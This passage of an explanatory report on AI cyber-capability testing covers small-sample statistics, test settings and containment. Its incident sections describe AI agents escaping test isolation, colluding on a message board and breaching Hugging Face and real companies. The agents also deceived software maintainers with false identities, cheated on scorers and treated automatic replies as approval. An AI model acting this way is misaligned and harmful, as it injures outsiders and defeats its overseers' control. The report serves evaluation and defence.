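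In AISI's tests that spring, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished in ten attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. Those three runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 completed steps, so the seven that failed averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Most of the improvement therefore came from the three runs that finished.

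A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, according to AISI's study of how fast these abilities are advancing. By July, the best models were finishing in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts, and Kimi K3 had finished once. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the range on average, so it no longer separates the strongest models well.

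A failure on a range can be hard to interpret. The first version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems. AISI found that it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure isn't good evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI's hardest range is Zero Energy, the hardened network that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and divided it into separately administered corporate, management and research areas. The models had no login and had to gain administrative control of the research area. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no planted attack route.

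Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the test. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly mastered The Last Ones, failed every time.

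Compared with a defended company network, The Last Ones lacked:

- people watching for an attack and responding to it
- defensive software, such as programs that block suspicious activity on a machine
- any penalty for setting off alarms
- the possibility that no route exists, since AISI had built one in

Zero Energy fixed the last of these and, with automated protection on its machines, part of the second. But AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it didn't work well in the simulation. Help Net Security notes that the network was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. Not all of these differences make the network easier to attack than a real one, because forgotten systems are often the easiest way in.

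In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that many live networks may be less secure than the simulated network. He also says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team.

AISI says its Zero Energy findings should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling", a phrase The Jakarta Post quotes. This is reasonable for the models' ability, since a better harness or a larger budget could only help them. But the findings are not a floor on the models' success against a defended company, because defenders could stop attacks that succeeded in the simulation.

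### How little ten runs prove

If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate on that network could be well above or below 30%. Evaluators usually express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result.

| Result on The Last Ones | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 each | 30% | 7% to 65% |
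| Newer Mythos Preview, 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |

These intervals overlap considerably. If the two versions' 20 runs, nine of them successful, were randomly divided into two groups of ten, the groups would differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time, so a gap this large would not be unusual even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good. The newer version may well be better, and its success on Cooling Tower supports that, but the change from 3 to 6 is weak evidence by itself.

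The difference between 7% and 65% also matters for the threat model. An attacker with five similar targets has about a 30% chance of breaking into at least one at a 7% success rate, and is almost certain to do so at 65%.

Zero successes are even easier to misread. If the true success rate is p, a model fails all n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with no successes:

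p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all ten attempts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 26%. The bound is one-sided because, with no successes, only the upper limit is uncertain. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones in ten attempts, but a model that finishes one time in four could have produced the same result. Ten failures are therefore not enough to report that a model "cannot" complete an attack.

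Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 attempts without a success. AISI puts the cost of one full-length run on The Last Ones at about $85 for Opus 4.6, so 299 runs would cost roughly $25,000. A large developer could afford that, but the money is probably better spent on scenarios where the answer is in doubt. AISI has released a tool called optstop that does this automatically, by continuing to run tests where the uncertainty is high and stopping where the estimate is precise enough.

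The same formula gives a lower bound for perfect scores. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy imply a true success rate of at least about 78% on that range. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they show little about how the model would do on others. Reducing that uncertainty requires testing on more networks. AISI has so few ranges that it treats their results as weaker evidence than its single-task results when comparing models.

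### Settings that should match the scenario

The same model can pass or fail the same test depending on how the testers set it up. No setup is neutral, so each setting has to match the threat scenario. A setting that is too generous makes the agent look more dangerous than it would be in that scenario, and one that is too strict makes it look safer.

Giving an agent more access, such as extra tools or credentials, usually raises its success rate. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so they skipped part of the intended attack. AISI hasn't measured how much this helped. It plans to fix the router and test the models from one starting position outside the network and one inside.

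A test can understate what an agent is able to do if it leaves out tools the agent could otherwise use. AISI switched off internet access for the Zero Energy test, so the models couldn't download tools as a human attacker could. The company's security-testing agent needs to be tested with exactly the credentials it holds, including any that a colleague left on its machine. These can be copies that work only on simulated servers.

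**Harness.** A simple harness, the software around a model, usually lowers the success rate. AISI says its own simple harness understates what models could do with a better one. One measured symptom is running out of context, the amount of text a model can work from at once. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), an AISI study of out-of-scope attacks, found that Claude Opus 4.8 frequently ran out of context during the tests, and says the model's rate of such attacks might have been higher in longer tests.

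The GTG-1002 group built an elaborate harness, so a test of misuse by a skilled group should use a good one. A test of a company's own agent should use the harness the company runs, even if it is poor, because testing with a better one could overstate what a hijacker would achieve.

**Time and token budget.** A small budget lowers the success rate. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks every time. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time. On The Last Ones, models were still making progress when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

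A time limit can matter just as much. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a 24-hour limit would have turned at least six of its 11 successes into failures. GPT-6.2 Astra, with a median of 15.4 hours, would then have looked far better, even though both models could complete Zero Energy.

The scenario should determine the test's budget of money and time. A criminal gang could easily afford the $429 that GPT-6 Astra's median run cost. If the scenario is a hijacked sales assistant that somebody checks every morning, a two-day run is unrealistic.

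Expert help raises an agent's success rate, so including it in a test overstates the danger from unaided novices, while leaving it out understates the danger from a skilled group. AISI says that a person steering the agent might have improved the Zero Energy results, but it didn't measure the effect. Its ranges are therefore a good test of an unattended agent but may understate the danger from GTG-1002, whose operators approved each stage.

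Leaving active defenders out of a test raises the agent's success rate. AISI's results can't be used to estimate by how much, because none of the ranges in those tests had a team responding. The retry calculation suggests that the effect could be large, depending on how noisy the agent is. Even without defenders, testers can record every action that would have set off an alarm and report how far the agent got before the first one.

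Turning safeguards off raises the success rate and suits some scenarios. UK AISI and CAISI disabled the safeguards of the American models they compared with Kimi K3 to measure ability. The results for those models therefore don't show what a novice could do with the public product. They are more relevant to an attacker who gets around the safeguards, which can be done quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem.

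An evaluator who has the resources should run the test with safeguards on and with them off. The results with safeguards off show what the model can do, and the difference between the two sets of results shows how much depends on the safeguards working.

### Testing whether a model stays in scope

AISI's September 2026 pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra is the most detailed published example of a scope test. AISI ran it because, in 10 of 122 runs of an earlier evaluation, it had found agents acting outside that evaluation's scope.

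*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 model-written scenarios in which an agent works on a difficult capture-the-flag challenge. The instructions list the parts of the network that are in scope. Most scenarios begin with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which failed, and the agent seems to have internet access by accident. It can therefore give up, keep trying, or look for help outside the permitted network.

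Other language models simulated the network, producing the output of every command, including the replies of people the agent tried to contact. AISI also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block harmful cyber activity, so the test measured the model's own behaviour.

The models sometimes looked for an outside project whose software the target seemed to use and tried to get malicious code into it, although nobody had asked them to attack outside software. In doing so, GPT-6 Astra sometimes created false identities and misled the project's maintainers.

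Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did. Some runs ended when the budget ran out while the agent was still trying, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

The 29.2% figure is useful mainly for comparing models and finding out which conditions matter. It is not an estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra attacks outsiders in normal use, because AISI's instructions for writing the scenarios included advice on what was likely to bring out the behaviour.

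AISI took the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had most often gone out of scope in early testing and added a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The most severe behaviour fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Any company can add such a sentence to its own agent's instructions for free. But the 95% interval for 4 of 49 is about 2% to 20%, so the sentence can't replace a harness that blocks forbidden addresses.

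Requests for permission gave less protection than they appeared to. In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for approval of a specific action in 82% of runs. Each time, the harness sent a standard reply telling it to continue and use its best judgement. The model treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automatic. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A company that runs an agent overnight should check what its harness sends when nobody is there to answer. A reply denying approval would be safer.

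A test like this should also record why an agent stayed in scope. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* found that most of the models it tested sometimes carried out these attacks, with Mythos 5 doing so most often. When models held back, some said an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while others cited practical obstacles. The overall rate counts both kinds of restraint as successes, but a model that stopped because of an obstacle may not stop when the obstacle is gone.

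Other tests rank the models differently. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The flagged cases included using a service's credential to read staff messages and changing a script to get around a safeguard. But Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol.

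Both sets of results can be right, because a newer model may overstep less in everyday work but more when it is stuck on a hard hacking task with an apparent way out. An evaluator should therefore look for the test that most resembles the planned deployment. For the company's security-testing agent, AISI's scenarios are the closer match.

### Contaminated tasks and cheating

A task is contaminated if its answer may have been in the model's training data. Contamination can raise the model's score without showing any skill that would work on a new target. The risk is high for benchmarks of published vulnerabilities, because security researchers often explain in public how a flaw works. ExploitBench uses flaws found after 2023, but the training data for a model trained in 2026 could include explanations of many of them.

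noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post, reports that the model's score on one benchmark fell from 100% to 39% when its makers rebuilt it without historical vulnerabilities. Contamination could explain much of the drop, but the new tasks may also be harder. A fairer comparison would use old and new flaws that experts had rated equally difficult. Private tasks and newly built networks avoid most of the problem, which is a good reason to give more weight to Zero Energy than to a public benchmark.

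Faulty tasks can bias a result either way. If a task is impossible because a server never starts, every model fails and looks safer than it is. If the testers leave an unintended shortcut, as in Zero Energy, models may succeed without the skill the task was meant to test. Testers can reduce these errors by having a human expert complete each task before any model tries it, and by checking any task that every model passes or fails.

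Models also cheat during tests. AISI reports finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Suppose an agent is supposed to break into a target to get a piece of hidden text, but finds the text in a file that the testers forgot to delete. The scoring program records a success, and only someone who reads the transcript, or searches it with software, would notice the problem. The evaluator should remove such successes from the capability score but record them separately, since an agent that breaks the rules of a test may also exceed its scope at work.

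### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently. In a capability test, the main worry is that it will deliberately do badly. In a scope test, recognition could bias the result in either direction. The model might behave well because it thinks somebody is watching, or attack because it thinks nothing is real.

GPT-6 Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes gave that possibility as a reason for attacking. Souly and colleagues accept that this may have increased the rate of attacks and may partly explain the gap between models. They still find the behaviour concerning because the model often attacked while unsure, and could describe the same target as both real and simulated at different points in a single run.

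The model was also sometimes wrong. In one case, it decided that a file's fingerprint was fake because it counted 63 characters instead of the correct 64. A model that makes such a mistake could attack a real company, believing the attack is part of an exercise. The reason a model states may also not be the true cause of its behaviour, because it can produce a justification for something it would have done anyway.

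It is hard to keep a model from realising that it is being tested. In one AISI experiment, an agent inside a restricted environment identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. Testers can correct the mistakes that models notice, as AISI did, and compare runs in which the model mentions a simulation with runs in which it doesn't. Even then, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

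### Uneven refusals

A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a program works without access to its source code. AISI got past these refusals simply by retrying a few times. Counting each refusal as a failure would have understated the model's reverse engineering ability.

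Uneven refusals can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model can solve 60 of 100 tasks but refuses half of those, and another can solve 40 and refuses none. The scores are 30 and 40, so the less capable model scores higher. An attacker who can rephrase a request or remove a model's safeguards would still prefer the more capable one. A useful report therefore gives the number of tasks each model solved, attempted but failed to solve, and refused.

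## Containing the test itself, and revising the threat model after incidents

When AISI tested whether agents stay in scope, it simulated everything they could attack. In other cyber evaluations in 2026, agents attacked real companies and people without being asked to. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI disclosed such cases between July and September.

An evaluator therefore needs a threat model for the test as well as for the agent, and both have the same parts. A cyber evaluation gives the agent hacking tools, a goal that requires breaking into something, and usually level 3 autonomy, where nobody approves its actions. Testers often switch off the safeguards too. A company would normally avoid this combination, and an evaluator can accept it only if the containment works. The people at risk are mostly outsiders who don't know about the test.

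### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a given vulnerability in a target program. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, and some ran for days. Each could run commands and install software through a shared internal service, but was supposed to have no contact with the internet or other agents.

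METR wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. The report estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

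The incident caused real but limited harm. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on other services whose passwords or keys were already exposed online.

Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The agents had also learned related habits in training, where some had earned rewards for getting around broken tasks.

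Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers to the benchmark, and OpenAI's report also describes them as trying to find solutions online. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. They expected the scorer to check their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI hadn't turned on any such check.

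METR's version seems better supported because it is based on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. However, METR had to leave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and found errors in their work. The difference matters for prevention because, on METR's account, keeping answers off the internet wouldn't have removed the agents' main reason for attacking, but removing the impossible tasks might have.

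There is also some disagreement about how avoidable the incident was. OpenAI calls it an outlier that required a rare combination of events. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own timeline supports Axios:

- On May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
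- On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared software service. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the flaw and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7.
- Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again.

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It says the leaders responsible for incidents didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time. METR can't settle whether OpenAI should have acted sooner, because their agreement didn't cover OpenAI's response or the effectiveness of its safeguards. OpenAI also chose the dates that METR examined and could redact non-public information, although METR says it noted any omission important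 to its conclusions.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, after another alert, and stopped ExploitGym. It later shut down the research model and restricted access to its weights. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already contacted law enforcement. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

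### Anthropic, Meta and a shared contractor

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of these runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. All six took place in capture-the-flag environments built by Irregular, the testing company whose GPT-6 Astra results appear above.

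The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. It set no limits on where to look for the hidden text. In fact, a misconfiguration had left the internet open, so the agents didn't need to defeat any barrier. The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, and it carried on each time.
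- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to go further.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic found the first signs on July 23, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and notified Irregular and the organisations on July 27. The two organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

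*The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that a later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found a case the first review had also missed, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 collected credentials from real systems. Anthropic says the larger scan found no other cases as severe as these four. METR has agreed to investigate the four independently.

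Anthropic considers its original three incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment. That fairly describes the false prompt and the open connection, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued after recognising a real target. Mythos 5 also noted early in its run that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the testers had staged everything.

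The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* instead treats the cases as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular ran the environments behind Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures and behind a separate incident involving OpenAI. Meta's case, the one in Senator Blunt Rochester's letter, also began with a misconfigured internet connection.

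Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that internet access was "unintentionally made available" in a few cases, that it has fixed the problems, and that its audit is continuing. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies but says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This is a sensible policy for any developer that hires a contractor, because the developer still chooses the model, the safeguards and the prompt. When several developers share a contractor, one faulty set-up can affect them all at once.

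### Open internet access at AISI

AISI first saw agents leave their scope in a set of 122 runs, which used seven models on two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In these runs, AISI deliberately provided an internet connection so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker could, and it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers for the same reason.

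Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of scope, compared with one of Sol's 35. The gap suggests that Mythos 5 may be more likely to go out of scope, but the runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being careful.

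AISI had assumed that agents would use the internet only to get tools. It also hadn't told them not to deceive people, because this hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training. Agents overstepped the permitted scope partly because errors in some prompts made them think there was no solution within it, but some did so even with the correct instructions.

The agents were active from July 25 to July 28, when AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert and later worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left there.

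### Comparing the causes

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, at Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Agents defeated it | Misconfigured, with the internet open | Internet access was deliberate |
| What agents knew about scope | Use only the specified vulnerability | No internet and no limits on targets | No instruction against targeting people online |
| Sharing between agents | About 1,200 agents on a message board | Not among the causes Anthropic lists | Later agents reused what one had left |
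| Delay before detection | Eight days after the intrusion began | About three months for the earliest of the first three | Up to three days |
| What led to the discovery | Hugging Face's disclosure and an internal alert | A review after OpenAI's disclosure | An alert about outgoing data |

ComplexDiscovery warns against confusing agents that act out of scope with agents that escape from a sandbox. The distinction affects which fix would have worked. A stronger sandbox wouldn't have helped AISI, because its agents used access that it had deliberately allowed. A list of permitted targets might have prevented some of the trouble at AISI and Irregular. It probably wouldn't have been enough at OpenAI, where METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and joined it anyway.

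The message board also makes it harder to distinguish a scope violation from hijacking. Agents abandoned their own tasks after reading messages from other agents, and some took on assignments from a few coordinators, even though no outsider had planted anything. METR says the agents may have treated these requests as instructions. An evaluator should therefore treat text from other agents as untrusted, even if the same developer runs all the agents.

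Late detection is the only cause that appears in all three columns. It matters most when there are many agents, because a single success can spread quickly.

### A containment checklist

Six checks follow from these cases. An evaluator should complete them before giving any agent offensive tools.

1. **Verify isolation from outside.** A simple program on the test machine should try to contact a server outside that the evaluator controls. If anything arrives, the test can't start. This would have caught an open connection like the one at Irregular. OpenAI blocked direct connections, so its environment might have passed. The check therefore has to include every shared service the agent can use, on the assumption that an agent may take control of it. Someone who didn't build the environment should do the checking.

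2. **List the permitted targets.** The list belongs in the prompt and in the network controls. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet at all if the prompt had clearly explained what was in scope. Everything else in the prompt should be true as well, because a false statement that there is no internet gives the agent a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. The evaluator should also check that fictional names don't match real web addresses and that each task has a solution.

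3. **Limit credentials and agent numbers.** Each run needs its own credentials, which expire when it ends. OpenAI had given many runs the same login for its software service, and the agents used it to leave messages for one another. The number of agents working at once should be no larger than the test requires.

4. **Monitor the test live.** The monitor should watch for actions outside the permitted list and be able to block them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company now has a classifier that detects attempts to escape or unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

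5. **Agree on a stop procedure.** The evaluator should decide in advance who can stop a test, which signs require it, and what happens if nobody answers. Staff need to be able to stop every copy at once and preserve the logs.

6. **Prepare contacts for affected third parties.** Someone should be responsible for notifying victims, with contact details ready for the main hosting companies and software registries. Outsiders also need a way to reach the evaluator. Hugging Face spent several days investigating an attacker it couldn't identify.

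A little arithmetic shows why the number of agents matters. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out (an invented figure). With n independent agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n

which is about 1% for 100 agents and 86% for 20,000. If the agents can't communicate, 20,000 of them would produce about two escapes on average. If they can, the first one out may show hundreds of others the way.

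Speed matters for the same reason. Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something concerning. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This is much better than the judgement on June 27 that the run could continue. But the agents on the message board sent an average of nearly 600 messages and files an hour, so an hour is enough time for them to share a discovery widely. An automatic block is safer, and people can decide afterwards whether to resume the test.

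OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. It also reports preliminary tests in which the system prompt and harness from its coding product made agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI chose these tests after it knew what had gone wrong. The next group of agents may communicate in a way the monitor doesn't recognise.

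Stopping a test can also take longer than expected. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, but it found another copy still running on July 29. On July 19, agents from a different model had regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. The stop procedure should therefore include a search for leftover accounts, files and keys before anyone starts another test.

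Containment makes tests less realistic, as it did in AISI's Zero Energy test, where the models couldn't download tools. One compromise is to copy the necessary tools into the environment beforehand. AISI is instead building finer network controls and now requires its staff to justify any internet access. If a test can't be both realistic and contained, testers should give up some realism, because a contained test's errors stay inside the test environment.

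### When to reopen the threat model

AISI says that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". An evaluator can guard against this delay by deciding in advance which events will trigger a review of the threat model, so that the review doesn't depend on somebody becoming worried.

| Event | An assumption it may break | What to test again |
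|---|---|---|
| New tool or permission | No combination of tools lets private data out | Isolation, and everything the new tool can contact or start |
| New model | The agent gives up when a task is too hard | Capability and scope tests, including with impossible tasks |
| New harness | The agent asks before it leaves its task | Approvals, scope tests and resistance to planted instructions |
| Incident, here or elsewhere | The control that failed elsewhere works here | The same assumption in this set-up, and old logs for missed cases |
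| Changed user group | Trained staff start the agent and read its alerts | Misuse scenarios, account security and who receives alerts |

Incidents at other organisations belong on the list of reasons to revise the threat model, because Anthropic found its own cases only after reading about OpenAI's. Hiring a contractor counts as a change of user group, since people outside the company then run the model and may see the alerts first. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's partners must now meet requirements before running unreleased models without safeguards.

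Evaluators can't repeat every test after every change, but if each scenario lists the assumptions it depends on, they can repeat just the tests that a change affects. For example, if the company with the security-testing agent finds that its practice lab is connected to the internet, it has to restore the six combinations it dropped partly because it assumed the lab was sealed.

For each affected scenario, the evaluator tests whether the assumption still holds. If it doesn't, the evaluator changes the control, repeats the test, and then tries a variation that the change wasn't designed for. OpenAI's experience in early July shows why the variation matters. The company removed the shared login from new runs and closed the flaw that agents had used, but the agents soon found another flaw in the same service and another way to exchange messages.

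The failed assumption needs a written record. One for Anthropic's case might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The test machines can't reach the internet |
| Why people believed it | Each company misunderstood what the other had set up, and neither had checked every connection |
| How it failed | The internet was open during tests from at least April |
| How people found out | A review of old transcripts in July, after another developer's disclosure |
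| Scenarios affected | Every offensive test in that contractor's environments |
| Change | Outside verification before each batch, and a monitor that can end a run |
| Test of the change | Open a connection on purpose and see whether both controls detect it |
| Still unknown | Whether the models would have stopped if the prompt had been accurate |

The record should also describe the agent's part in the incident. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an investigation should establish, among other things, which models and safeguards were involved, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether copies colluded, and whether the planned fixes address the cause. The investigation may take weeks or months, so the first version of the record will have gaps.

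Later versions of the threat model shouldn't overwrite earlier ones. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the public accounts changed as the investigations continued, and that one edit weakened an earlier statement about answer keys. Dubach argues for dated corrections that preserve what an organisation knew at each point. These corrections would also show the next evaluator how long a mistaken assumption lasted and what exposed it.

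How broadly the evaluator words the assumption also matters. After July 5, OpenAI could have written "this flaw in the software service gives agents administrator access", and repairing the flaw would have been enough. If it had written "agents can't use the shared service to communicate or reach the internet", the repair and the new login rules would have covered only part of the problem, and the evaluations would have had to wait until OpenAI had tested the rest.
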